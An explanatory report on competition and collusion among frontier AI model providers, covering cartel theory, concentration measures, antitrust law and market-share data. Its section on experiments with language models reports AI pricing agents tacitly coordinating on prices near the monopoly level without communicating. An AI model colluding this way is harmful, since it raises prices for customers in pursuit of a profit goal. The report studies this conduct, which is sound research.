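# Competition and collusion among providers of frontier AI models

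## What is collusion, and what holds it together?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given time. A handful of companies make such models, the best known being OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta and xAI compete with them in the United States, and several Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone with the hardware can download and run. A model provider is a company that develops a model and sells access to it. Individuals mostly pay providers a monthly subscription. Software companies connect their products to a model through an API, the interface that carries their requests, and pay by the token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word. Many businesses buy the same models from a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft, which resells them alongside storage and computing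 power.

A provider must spend a very large amount on chips, electricity and staff to train a frontier model before any customer pays. Answering one more request then costs little. A provider that charged only the cost of each request would never recover what it spent on training, so a price well above that cost is not in itself a sign that anything is wrong.

High prices in such a market can have different causes. A provider with a plainly better model has market power of its own and can charge more without any help from rivals. Under tacit collusion, each provider keeps its price up or its quality down because it expects the others to retaliate if it competes harder, though they have made no agreement. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, written for the European Commission, stress that tacit collusion need not involve any communication. Economists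 call it collusion only because the outcome may look like a cartel's, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that "tacit coordination" would be a better term for lawyers.

Explicit collusion means that rivals agree, in words or by clear mutual assurance, to compete less. For example, two heads of sales might agree over the phone on a minimum price per million tokens. Rivals can also cooperate lawfully on work that leaves them free to compete for customers. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's models, which Felstead (2025) cites as an example of useful collaboration in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*. "Coordination" is the general word for rivals aligning their conduct, whether lawfully or not.

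According to the Justice Department's *Guideline 3*, part of the US merger guidelines, firms can coordinate on any dimension of competition, including product features, customers, wages and geography as well as price. Model providers could also coordinate on usage limits, who gets access, and how soon they release new models.

### Why a cartel is hard to keep together

Each member of a cartel gains from the high price but would gain more by undercutting it slightly while the others keep to it. So rivals who want to collude have to settle on terms, notice when someone breaks them, and be able to punish the cheater. Economists have a simple model of when the threat of punishment is enough to deter cheating.

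Suppose N firms sell an identical product, have the same cost per unit and set their prices afresh each period. At the collusive price the whole market yields a profit of π per period, which the firms split equally. Let δ, the discount factor, be the weight a firm gives to a dollar of profit next period relative to a dollar now. If the interest rate per period is R, then δ = 1/(1 + R). A firm that keeps to the terms forever earns

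π/N + δπ/N + δ²π/N + … = (π/N)/(1 − δ).

A firm that cheats shaves its price by a trivial amount, wins every customer and earns almost the whole of π, once. From the next period on, its rivals respond by dropping their prices to cost, and nobody earns anything more. Cheating is therefore worth π. Collusion holds if keeping to the terms is worth at least as much:

(π/N)/(1 − δ) ≥ π, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

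| Equal firms | Each firm's share of the profit | Lowest δ at which collusion holds | Highest interest rate per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.67 | 50% |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0.80 | 25% |

The profit π cancels out, so the size of the market makes no difference in this model. Ivaldi and colleagues give two reasons why the number of firms does matter. With more rivals, a cheater can take more customers from others, and it has less to lose because its own share of the collusive profit is smaller. If δ is 0.6, two firms can sustain the full monopoly price, but adding a third drives the price down to cost.

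Taken literally, though, the condition is very easy to meet. At an interest rate of 10 percent per period, δ is about 0.91, and collusion would hold with as many as eleven firms. API prices can change within days, so the relevant period is short and the interest rate over it is tiny. If impatience were the only obstacle, nearly every market with a few sellers would be a cartel, and many are not. One reason is that δ reflects both the interest rate and the chance that the arrangement will collapse for some other reason, such as a new entrant, which leaves less future profit to protect. The simple model also leaves out other obstacles to collusion.

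The theory assumes that the firms know which terms they are keeping to. Once δ passes the threshold, they can sustain any price between cost and the monopoly price, so the theory allows many outcomes. Ivaldi and colleagues admit that economists can say little about which of them a given industry will reach, or whether it will reach a collusive one at all. Firms can settle on terms by talking, which gives cartels a good reason to meet despite the legal danger.

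The model also assumes that rivals detect cheating after one period. If they take k periods, the cheater collects the whole market's profit for k periods, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/N. For three firms, a delay of two periods raises the minimum δ from 0.67 to 0.82, and a delay of five raises it to 0.92. A secret discount to one large customer is harder to detect than a cut in a published price.

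Punishment has to meet two conditions. The cheater must lose more from it than the cheating brought in, and carrying it out must be in the other firms' own interest when the time comes. The second condition is harder to judge because a price war hurts every firm involved. The mildest punishment is a return to ordinary competition. Harsher ones include a temporary war with prices below the normal level, or an attack aimed at the cheater alone. In the *Compagnie Maritime Belge* case, which Ivaldi and colleagues cite, shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a chosen rival's vessels. Most of the other market features that make collusion more likely, from similar products to barriers to entry, work through one of these requirements or through δ.

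### One market in numbers

Suppose buyers want Q = 100 − 10P units at a price of P dollars, and each unit, perhaps a large block of tokens, costs $2 to supply. Competition between identical firms pushes the price down to $2, and buyers take 80 units.

Firms that collude fully will charge $6, the price that maximises their combined profit, (P − 2)(100 − 10P). Buyers now take 40 units and the firms earn $4 on each, a profit of $160. Buyers' gain from the market (what they would have been willing to pay minus what they do pay) falls from $320 to $80. Of the $240 they lose, $160 goes to the firms. The other $80, which economists call the deadweight loss, goes to nobody. It comes from the 40 units that buyers would have taken at $2 but don't buy at $6. Those units were worth between $2 and $6 each to buyers, $160 in all, and would have cost $80 to supply, so the loss is $80.

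If three firms share the collusive profit, each earns 53.3 per period. If one of them cuts its price to $5.99, it sells just over 40 units and earns almost 160, about 106.7 more than its share, but it loses 53.3 in every later period. Those lost profits are worth 480 today if δ is 0.9, which makes cheating unprofitable, but only 53.3 if δ is 0.5, which makes it profitable. The gain and the loss are equal at δ = 0.67, which matches the formula.

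This example fits AI badly in assuming that the cheater can serve the entire market overnight, because a provider short of chips could not. Suppose each of the three firms can supply at most 20 units. The cheater now earns 80 instead of 160, which makes cheating less attractive. But the punishment is also milder, because its rivals face the same limit. When all three produce at capacity, 60 units sell at $4 and each firm still earns 40 per period. The firm compares 53.3 per period from colluding with 80 once and 40 thereafter from cheating, and the threshold is again 0.67, though the exact match depends on the numbers chosen. In general, a shortage of computing power reduces both the gain from cheating and the severity of the punishment, so the shortage alone does not determine whether collusion becomes easier or harder to sustain.

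Training costs also make collusion harder to infer from prices. Suppose each of the three firms must also spend 40 per period on training. At the "competitive" price of $2, which covers only the running cost, each firm loses 40 per period, which it cannot do forever. To break even, the firms need a combined margin of 120, and the lowest price that delivers it is $4. Firms can therefore charge twice the running cost and still earn no profit, so comparing a provider's price with its cost per request reveals very little about whether it colludes. The condition for collusion does not change, provided the firms pay the 40 whether or not the cartel survives, because the same sum is subtracted from both sides.

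### Measuring concentration

Because the number of firms matters so much, competition authorities need a way to count them that accounts for differences in size. The standard measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage market share. The Justice Department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 percent, for an HHI of 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. A monopoly has an HHI of 10,000, and a market of many small firms has an HHI close to zero.

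Under the 2023 US Merger Guidelines, a market with an HHI between 1,000 and 1,800 is moderately concentrated, and one above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger is likely to harm competition if it raises the HHI by more than 100 in a highly concentrated market. If the two smaller firms in the example merged, the index would rise by 800, to 3,400. The 2010 guidelines were less strict, with thresholds of 2,500 for a highly concentrated market and 200 for the increase, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The 2023 Merger Guidelines* (2024).

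The 2023 guidelines remained in effect after the administration that wrote them left office. Ferguson (2025), as chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), kept them in force in *Merger Guidelines*, a memo to FTC staff. The FTC quoted him as arguing that constant turnover undermines an agency's credibility. The acting head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division told his staff to use them "until further notice". Lawyers still worked from them in 2026. Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026) describes them as continuing to shape merger review, and Mondaq's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), a review of the third quarter, uses their test for the rescue of a failing company.

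The HHI translates into the model above only when firms are the same size. N equal firms give an HHI of 10,000/N, so the collusion threshold is 1 − HHI/10,000, and a market at the 1,800 line needs a δ of 0.82. Ivaldi and colleagues show that when firms differ in size, a firm with a market share of s will keep to the terms only if δ ≥ 1 − s, so the smallest firm is the most tempted to cheat. In the Justice Department's example, the HHI of 2,600 would suggest a threshold of 0.74, but the firms with 20 percent need 0.80. Inequality between firms raises the HHI but makes collusion harder. Shares are also partly a result of deeper differences in cost and quality, as Ivaldi and colleagues point out, and investigators should focus on those differences. A high HHI is a reason to look closely at a market, but it is neither illegal nor proof of collusion.

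### Where the law draws the line

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by their associations, and "concerted practices" that have the object or effect of restricting competition. Both rules require some kind of understanding between separate firms. A provider that reads its rivals' price lists and decides on its own not to undercut them has reached no such understanding. Purely tacit collusion therefore generally falls outside both rules, even if customers pay the same $6 that a cartel would have charged.

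Scholars have argued for decades about whether this gap makes sense. Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor who later ran the Antitrust Division, defended it in 1962. He argued that a firm with few rivals cannot help considering their likely reactions, and that no court could sensibly order it to set prices as if it were unaware of them. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that keeping a price high in the expectation that others will follow is much like making an offer, which the others accept by following, and that penalties could deter this conduct as they deter any other cartel. They disagreed mainly about whether a judge can describe the forbidden conduct clearly enough for a firm to avoid it, and courts have largely sided with Turner.

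The Justice Department's guideline on coordination treats both tacit coordination and explicit collusion as harms to competition. Because antitrust agencies often cannot challenge tacit coordination once it exists, they try to block mergers that would make it more likely.

European law goes somewhat further than American law. In the *Dyestuffs* case of 1972, the European Court of Justice described a concerted practice as one in which firms knowingly substitute practical cooperation for the risks of competition, without reaching an agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that the European Commission relies on this broad concept in its work on pricing algorithms, where it need only show a concerted practice or an exchange of business data between rivals. Parallel prices alone rarely suffice, however, because the same court held in the *Wood Pulp* judgment of 1993 that they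 prove a concerted practice only if there is no other plausible explanation.

Cartels seldom leave a signed contract, so courts in both systems have to infer agreements from circumstances. American judges start from parallel conduct and then look for "plus factors", which are facts that make an agreement a better explanation than independent choice. One is that a firm did something that made sense only if it knew its rivals would do the same, such as raising prices while it had idle capacity and was losing customers. Others are a motive to conspire, a sudden change of practice by all the firms at once, and meetings or messages between the people who set prices. Communication between rivals is much stronger evidence of a conspiracy than motive is. Firms in any market with few sellers have a motive to keep prices high, so motive does little to distinguish a conspiracy from tacit collusion.

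Three Supreme Court cases show when parallel conduct can support a finding of agreement. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain sent one letter to eight film distributors, named all eight as recipients, and proposed restrictions that would work only if all of them joined in. The distributors went along, and the Court inferred a conspiracy among them without proof that they had discussed the letter with one another. In *Theatre Enterprises* (1954), a suburban cinema complained that every distributor had refused it new films. The Court found that the identical refusals did not establish an agreement, since each distributor had its own business reasons. *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) concerned regional telephone companies that stayed out of one another's territory. The Court ruled that the suit should be dismissed at the outset because the complaint described parallel conduct but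 offered too little to suggest an agreement.

Suppose three model providers raise their API prices by a fifth in the same week. A rise in the cost of chips might explain it, or two of them might simply have followed the first. A customer who sued on those facts alone would probably lose, but would have a stronger case if the providers had each sent their unpublished price plans to a common adviser a month earlier. Recent disputes over pricing software depend on nearly the same distinction. Mayer Brown summarise two federal appeals rulings, issued within eleven months of each other, as resting on one factual issue, whether the software pools confidential information from competitors. The claim can go forward if it does, but fails if the software works on each client's data separately. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) describes an allegation of the same type by food companies that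 sued sugar refiners in 2026. The companies claim that since 2019 the refiners had passed private price and supply data to one another through a market analyst.

Section 1 forbids only unreasonable restraints, so an agreement between rivals does not always violate it. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers or territories, as automatically unlawful, or unlawful per se. The defendants cannot argue that their price was fair, and the Justice Department can prosecute the individuals involved as criminals. For most other agreements, courts apply the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show a substantial harm to competition. The defendants may answer with a benefit to competition, but the plaintiff can still win by showing that they could have achieved that benefit in a less restrictive way. The third paragraph of Article 101 is a rough counterpart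 to this test. It exempts an agreement that improves production or technical progress, passes a fair share of the gain to consumers, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition in place. Both tests depend heavily on which benefits count, and it is uncertain how far the American test counts public benefits unrelated to competition.

Much cooperation between rivals is lawful. The Justice Department and the FTC said in February 2026 that many collaborations among competitors help the economy, for instance by paying for innovation that no single firm would fund. The agencies had no general guidance in force at the time, because they had withdrawn their 2000 guidelines in December 2024, and they asked for comments on what might replace them. As Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains, the old guidelines included a safety zone,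 under which the agencies would not challenge a collaboration whose participants together held no more than 20 percent of each affected market. A project that joined several of the largest model providers would presumably have exceeded that limit.

Felstead argues that legal uncertainty alone can deter providers from working together on safety, even where a court would have allowed it. He lists several forms of cooperation, some much closer to a cartel than others. When providers report dangerous incidents to one another or share methods for testing models, each remains free to improve its product and cut its price. Pooling computing power for safety research ties them together slightly more. His list also includes a joint promise to pause development once a model crosses some danger threshold, which would restrict what providers make and when they sell it. Whether rivals may lawfully make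 such a promise was disputed in 2026.

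## Which features of a market make collusion more likely?

The basic condition, δ ≥ 1 − 1/N, applies to identical firms that sell one product at one cost and never face a new entrant. Ivaldi and colleagues change these assumptions one at a time to see whether the minimum δ rises or falls. A market feature that lowers it makes collusion easier. Most of their examples have two firms, for which the basic condition gives a minimum δ of 0.5.

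Having more firms raises the threshold. It should also make it harder for them to settle on a price without talking, though Ivaldi and colleagues admit that economists have written little about this second effect.

### Entry, speed and visibility

High prices attract newcomers, so collusion cannot last without some barrier to entry. Even the prospect of entry weakens it. Suppose that in each future period, with probability μ, a newcomer appears, sells at cost and then leaves. The two established firms earn nothing in that period, whether or not one of them has cheated, so a cheater has less to lose. The condition for collusion becomes δ ≥ 1/(2 − μ). If μ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.67, the same as if a third firm had joined permanently.

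Collusion is easier to sustain when firms can change their prices often, because they can punish a cheater quickly. If two firms set their prices once a year instead of once a month, the minimum monthly δ needed to sustain collusion rises from 0.5 to 0.94. Buyers can make collusion harder by placing larger, less frequent orders. The US government has bought vaccines in bulk, which made it more tempting to undercut rivals on each contract and delayed the next chance to retaliate.

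Quick punishment is of little use if firms can't tell when a rival has cheated. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a market with two firms, where each sees only its own sales and demand sometimes vanishes for a period by chance. A firm that sells nothing can't tell whether its rival undercut it or demand vanished. If it always assumed that demand had vanished, its rival would cheat. So the firms have to start a price war whenever one of them sells nothing, even if neither has cheated, and return to the high price later. With a δ of 0.9, the price war must last two periods to deter cheating if demand vanishes one time in five, and eight periods if it vanishes two times in five. If demand vanishes at least half the time, a price war of any length fails to deter cheating.

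Colluding firms can spot a cheater much more easily from figures for each firm than from industry totals, and old figures help little. When products differ, it is unclear what counts as cheating even if prices are visible. If a firm keeps its price but improves its product, its rivals have no obvious way to tell whether it has broken an unspoken understanding.

### Differences between firms

Collusion is harder to sustain when firms have different costs. Suppose two firms serve the earlier market, in which buyers want 100 − 10P units, and one has a cost of $2 per unit and the other $3. They charge $6 and split the 40 units equally, so the low-cost firm earns $80 per period. If it cheats, it earns almost $160 once, and in the price war that follows it can still sell 70 units at just under $3 and earn about $70 per period. Because the war reduces its profit so little, it will keep to the agreement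 only if δ is at least 0.89, compared with 0.5 if the firms had equal costs. The firms also disagree about the price, because the high-cost firm would prefer $6.50.

Competition lawyers call a firm a maverick if its incentives lead it to undercut or outpace its rivals, and the low-cost firm here is a natural candidate. Its rivals can try to win its cooperation by letting it have a larger share of sales. If it gets 64 percent, the threshold for both firms falls to 0.64. But it is hard to see how the firms would arrive at that split without talking.

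Differences in capacity also make collusion harder to sustain. A firm with a lot of spare capacity can take many customers by cheating, and rivals already running at full capacity cannot increase output in response.

The effect of differences between products is less clear. If customers have strong preferences between two products of equal quality, a price cut wins few of them, so cheating is less profitable. But a rival's retaliatory price cut also does less damage, so punishment is weaker. Much like the low-cost firm, a firm with a better product has more to gain from cheating and less to fear from a price war.

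### Ties between rivals

Cross-ownership usually reduces the gain from cheating on a collusive arrangement. Suppose each of two firms owns a passive stake of α in the other, which gives it a share of the profits but no say in decisions. A firm that undercuts its rival then destroys profits it partly owns, and the condition for sustaining collusion falls to δ ≥ (1 − α)/2, or 0.4 with stakes of 20 percent. This assumes that a price war still drives profits to zero. In practice, the stakes may make the firms compete less fiercely even when they are not colluding, which makes a return to ordinary competition a milder punishment for cheating.

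Firms that meet in several markets can punish cheating in all of them at once. This makes collusion easier when the firms' strengths differ across markets, but not when the markets are identical, because a firm that cheats will expect punishment everywhere and so cheat everywhere. Suppose two markets are equally large, and one firm has 30 percent of the first and 70 percent of the second, while its rival has the reverse. Collusion in either market alone requires a discount factor (δ) of at least 0.7, because the smaller firm is tempted to cheat at any lower value. Across both markets, each firm has half of the total profit, so the threshold falls to 0.5.

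### Growth and innovation

Growing demand makes collusion easier, because the gain from cheating today is small compared with the later profits at stake. If demand grows at a rate g per period, (1 + g)δ replaces the discount factor δ. European courts and the Commission, however, have often treated growth as an obstacle to collusion. Ivaldi and colleagues reconcile the two views by pointing out that growth attracts new firms, so its net effect depends on the barriers to entry. Fluctuating demand makes collusion harder, because during a boom firms can gain more by cheating now than they would lose later.

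Innovation works against collusion for two reasons, according to Ivaldi and colleagues. A firm that may soon fall behind has less reason to protect future profits, and a firm that has pulled far ahead has less to fear from its rivals' retaliation. The basic condition can take in the first of these. Suppose that in each period a firm has a chance h of losing its position for good. It then counts on next period's collusive profit only with probability 1 − h, so collusion needs

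δ(1 − h) ≥ 1 − 1/N.

With δ = 0.97, this fails once h exceeds about 0.31 for three firms and about 0.18 for five.

Whether a firm's risk is close to those figures depends on the length of a period, which is the time rivals need to notice a price cut and respond. Suppose a firm has an even chance of losing its position within a year, and δ is 0.97 per quarter. If its rivals respond after a quarter, h is 0.16 and δ(1 − h) is 0.82, which is enough to sustain collusion among three firms and barely enough for five. If they need a year, δ(1 − h) is 0.44, which is too low even for two. In this model, innovation prevents collusion only when firms lose their positions quickly relative to the time rivals take to respond to a price cut.

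The formula assumes that a displaced firm never recovers. A firm that has fallen behind may catch up with its next product, so this assumption overstates the effect of innovation. The formula also leaves out the possibility that a firm pulls ahead and no longer needs its rivals' cooperation, which understates the effect. Growth in demand, which the formula omits, makes collusion easier. If demand grows by 10 percent per period, three firms can collude with an h of up to about 0.38. Finally, the formula takes h as given, but firms could reduce h by agreeing to innovate more slowly, and could then find it easier to keep their prices up as well.

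### What real cartels show

Theory predicts the direction of each effect but not its size, so studies of actual cartels are useful. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviewed a wide range of empirical studies and concluded that many cartels survive. The average duration across the studies was about five years, but durations fell into two clusters, with many cartels collapsing almost at once and others lasting much longer.

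Levenstein and Suslow found that cheating brought down some cartels, but that entry by new firms and the need to renegotiate terms when conditions changed were greater threats. Many price wars were disputes over how to divide the market. The simple model does not include such disputes because its conditions never change. Successful cartels often built an organisation that could adjust the terms, monitor members and raise barriers to entry.

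Levenstein and Suslow later studied contemporary international cartels directly in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011). They estimated the chance that a cartel would end in a given year, and separated cartels that authorities ended from those that fell apart through cheating, quarrels or entry. The risk of either kind of ending rose significantly after 1995, when authorities stepped up their pursuit of international cartels. Market interest rates had no significant effect on how long cartels lasted, but differences in individual firms' discount rates did. They found that financially weak members were an important cause of breakdown. A firm short of cash needs money now, so its δ is low.

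Cartels with a plan for compensating members when demand shifted were less likely to break up, while those that punished suspected cheats were more likely to. The second finding can still fit the theory that the threat of punishment sustains collusion, because an effective threat seldom has to be carried out, and a cartel that keeps punishing its members is probably in trouble already. Trade associations seem to have helped members communicate and stay together, but also to have left evidence that helped authorities catch them.

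The effect of sharing information is hard to measure for a similar reason, since cartels that expect trouble may share more. Zhou studied 135 cartels that the European Commission had discovered since 1980 and found no significant link in the raw data between how long a cartel lasted and whether its members exchanged private data and made payments to one another based on it. Zhou then used differences in the firms' languages, which make such exchanges harder, to separate cause from effect. The corrected results were consistent with the prediction that these practices make cartels last longer.

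This evidence comes mainly from discovered cartels, which are a biased sample. A cartel that lasts longer has more chances to be caught. If authorities had a 15 percent chance of uncovering a cartel each year, they would find 15 percent of those lasting one year and about 80 percent of those lasting ten. The sample also misses the best-hidden cartels, which biases it in the opposite direction. Some European countries, including Finland and Sweden, once permitted cartels that registered with the government. Their records don't depend on detection, but they describe cartels that had no need to hide.

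The sample includes no cases of tacit collusion. Davies and Olczak (2008) suggest that firms may form cartels only where they cannot collude tacitly, because tacit collusion is legally safer. If so, prosecuted cartels would be most common in markets where tacit collusion is difficult, such as those with many firms, and a study of cartels alone could be misleading about how much the number of firms matters.

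*Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) uses merger cases to infer when the European Commission thought tacit collusion likely. The Commission treated it as rare and largely confined to markets with two firms of roughly equal size. This is only indirect evidence of when tacit collusion occurs, because the Commission could be wrong.

### Experiments with people

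In a laboratory, researchers can change the number of firms and hold everything else fixed. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two Are Few and Four Are Many*, had people act as firms and choose how much to produce in markets with two, three, four or five sellers. They found some collusion in markets with two sellers. Markets with three tended to produce about as much as theory predicts when a few firms compete without colluding, and those with four or five produced at least that much.

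*Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies* (Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr, 2018) combined a meta-analysis of oligopoly experiments with new experiments and found that tacit collusion declined from two sellers to three, and again from three to four. The participants played for small sums over a short time and mostly could not talk to each other, so the results are better evidence that adding sellers reduces collusion than of how many sellers a real industry needs to prevent it.

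### Experiments with language models

Since about 2024, researchers have put language models in place of the human participants. Each model runs a simulated shop. In every round it receives past prices, its own sales and an instruction to maximise profit, then sets a price without communicating with its rivals. A formula then divides the customers among the shops. Researchers compare the results with the competitive price, at which no seller could earn more by changing only its own price, and the monopoly price, which maximises the sellers' joint profit. A common measure is the collusion index, which is 0 when sellers earn the competitive profit and 1 when they earn the monopoly profit.

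*Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) compared markets with two and three sellers over 300 rounds, with the same model running every shop in a market. Of the eight models tested in both settings, four had an index above zero with two sellers, and adding a third cut the index by roughly half or more for all four. It fell from 0.98 to 0.36 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 0.56 to 0.27 for GPT-5. The other four models earned less than the competitive profit in both settings. The three-seller results come from only six runs per model and varied widely, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

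In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested markets with up to five sellers, all run by a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model. They did ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds for each number of sellers. They compared every result with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Because the competitive price falls as sellers join, this understates how far prices rose above the competitive level in the larger markets. Lee and Park give the right benchmarks for three sellers, and Lee (2026) gives them for four in *Who Leads and Who Collects*. The benchmarks for five can be calculated from the same demand formula.

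| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | How far towards monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | About three quarters |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | All the way |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | About two fifths |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | About a quarter |

Five sellers had the lowest price in the final round because they never settled on a common one. Adding sellers did eventually weaken collusion here, but adding a third did not. In Lee and Park's experiment, the third seller made a large difference. The models' behavior fits the theory that more sellers weaken collusion, but the change came at a different number of sellers than the theory predicts.

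Keppo and colleagues also tested unequal sellers. Two patient sellers, told to use a δ of 0.95, had priced 22 percent above the competitive level. That figure fell to 10 percent when one seller was told to consider only the current round, and to 7 percent when one could not see its rival's past prices. Both results fit the theory that patience and transparency make collusion easier to sustain. A difference in model size had almost no effect on the price. When a model with 32 billion parameters faced one with 14 billion, prices were still 21 percent above the competitive level, though they took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model tended to set a stable price, and the smaller one learned to follow. Unequal ability therefore need not disrupt collusion as unequal costs do.

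In a smaller test with GPT-5-mini, Keppo and colleagues added an instruction not to collude. Two patient sellers charged $2.31 without the instruction, which is above the monopoly price, and $1.04 with it, barely above the cost of $1. The instruction pushed the price below the ordinary competitive level, since a seller acting purely in its own interest would have charged about $1.47.

Real competitors may well use models from different companies. Lee tested this in markets of four sellers, using the cheapest models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepSeek with their reasoning at a minimum, in eleven combinations with 20 runs of 200 rounds each. When all four sellers used the same model, the index was 0.79 for Claude, 0.72 for Gemini, 0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.15 for GPT. GPT's index was negative because its sellers' prices drifted to an average of $2.62, so far above the monopoly price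 that they lost customers, not because they competed hard.

Mixing models in a market did not reliably reduce collusion. The average collusion index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in uniform ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. A market with two Gemini and two Claude sellers reached 0.92, the highest of any combination, while a market with one seller of each model reached 0.02. Lee attributes much of the pattern to opening prices. Gemini always started at $3.00, and markets with two Gemini sellers tended to settle at higher prices than markets where the same partner models sold without Gemini. However, most of the individual comparisons are not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

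The way these prices stayed high also makes it harder to call the result collusion. In theory, colluding sellers keep their prices high because they fear retaliation. After the first 30 rounds, Gemini lowered its own price in response to a new undercut only 22 percent of the time, and Claude only 18 percent. In markets shared with DeepSeek, the Gemini sellers charged about six cents more and earned less, round after round. High prices that last without punishment may result more from inertia than from strategy, and a seller that tried to exploit that inertia might bring them down.

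Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that models could keep prices high when they saw their rivals' full price history and chose a new price every round. Models that saw only summaries of their own profits, and updated their pricing plans less often, moved towards competition. This fits the theory that transparency and frequent price changes make collusion easier, but the two set-ups differed in several ways, so the experiment doesn't show whether either feature caused the higher prices.

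The sellers in these experiments are all simulated shops. The results show how market structure can affect agents that set prices. They are not evidence about how OpenAI or Google prices its own models, because people at those companies set those prices under quite different conditions.

### The risk factors

The table lists the direction in which each feature pushes when the others stay the same.

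| Feature | Effect on collusion | Evidence and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Easier | Experiments with people and language models broadly agree, but not on where the change comes |
| High barriers to entry | Easier | Entry is a leading cause of breakdown in real cartels |
| Frequent price changes | Easier | Large, infrequent contracts have the opposite effect |
| Visible prices and sales | Easier | Supported by experiments with language models; recent data on individual firms help most |
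| Unequal costs, quality or capacity | Harder | A larger share for the stronger firm can offset this |
| Similar products | Easier to settle terms | The effect on the incentive to cheat is unclear |
| Growing demand | Easier if entry is difficult | Harder if growth attracts newcomers |
| Fluctuating demand | Harder | Real cartels last longer with a plan for compensating members |
| Rapid innovation | Harder | Depends on how fast firms lose their positions relative to how fast rivals respond |
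| Cross-ownership | Usually easier | Can also soften punishment |
| Contact in several markets | Easier if the firms' strengths differ | No effect if the markets are identical |
| A financially weak or impatient firm | Harder | Supported by cartel studies and experiments with language models |

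## How concentrated is the supply of frontier models, and can newcomers enter?

Collusion is easiest when there are few firms and high barriers to entry. It is hard to measure how concentrated the supply of frontier models is. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both unlisted and did not disclose their finances, so analysts had to estimate their sales from other firms' spending records (Kitson 2026, *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*). Some of the people who publish market shares have also invested in one of the providers.

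### The published shares

Usage figures for consumer chatbots usually come from Similarweb, which sells estimates of web traffic. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports Similarweb's estimates of each chatbot's share of browser visits for September 2026. These estimates leave out phone apps and undercount Microsoft's Copilot, which people mostly use inside Windows and Office.

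Graphite, a marketing agency, added app use to Similarweb's data and got very different results, with ChatGPT receiving 81.4% of AI assistant traffic, according to the Russian site iXBT's *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026). Graphite counted 61.35 billion ChatGPT sessions in September, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). That is about ten times the number of browser visits Similarweb counted. Neither firm has an obvious stake in which chatbot leads, though Graphite, as a marketing agency, gains if its clients think chatbots matter.

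The most recent estimate for business customers comes from *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026), a report by a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic. The report draws on a survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers, according to a Chinese newspaper article, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026).

Developers can also buy access through a marketplace such as OpenRouter, which sends each request to the company whose model they choose. OpenRouter publishes its traffic figures and benefits when customers shop around. Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports shares of OpenRouter requests for one week in October.

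| What is counted | Largest shares (percent) | HHI | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot visits in a browser, September 2026 | ChatGPT 56.4, Gemini 25.0, Claude 9.6 | 3,920 | Similarweb |
| Chatbot sessions including apps, July to September 2026 | ChatGPT 81.4, Claude 6.8, Gemini 5 | 6,720 | Graphite, using Similarweb data |
| Enterprise spending on model APIs, September 2026 | Anthropic 55, OpenAI 31, Google 9 | 4,070 to 4,090 | Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic |
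| Requests on OpenRouter, 5 to 11 October 2026 | DeepSeek 24.5, OpenAI 18.6, Google 17.8, Zhipu 13.4 | About 1,500 | OpenRouter |

Only the OpenRouter figure is below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market. Enterprise spending has become more concentrated. A year earlier, Menlo estimated Anthropic's share at 40 percent, OpenAI's at 27 and Google's at 21, which gives an HHI between 2,770 and 2,910, depending on how other firms divided the rest.

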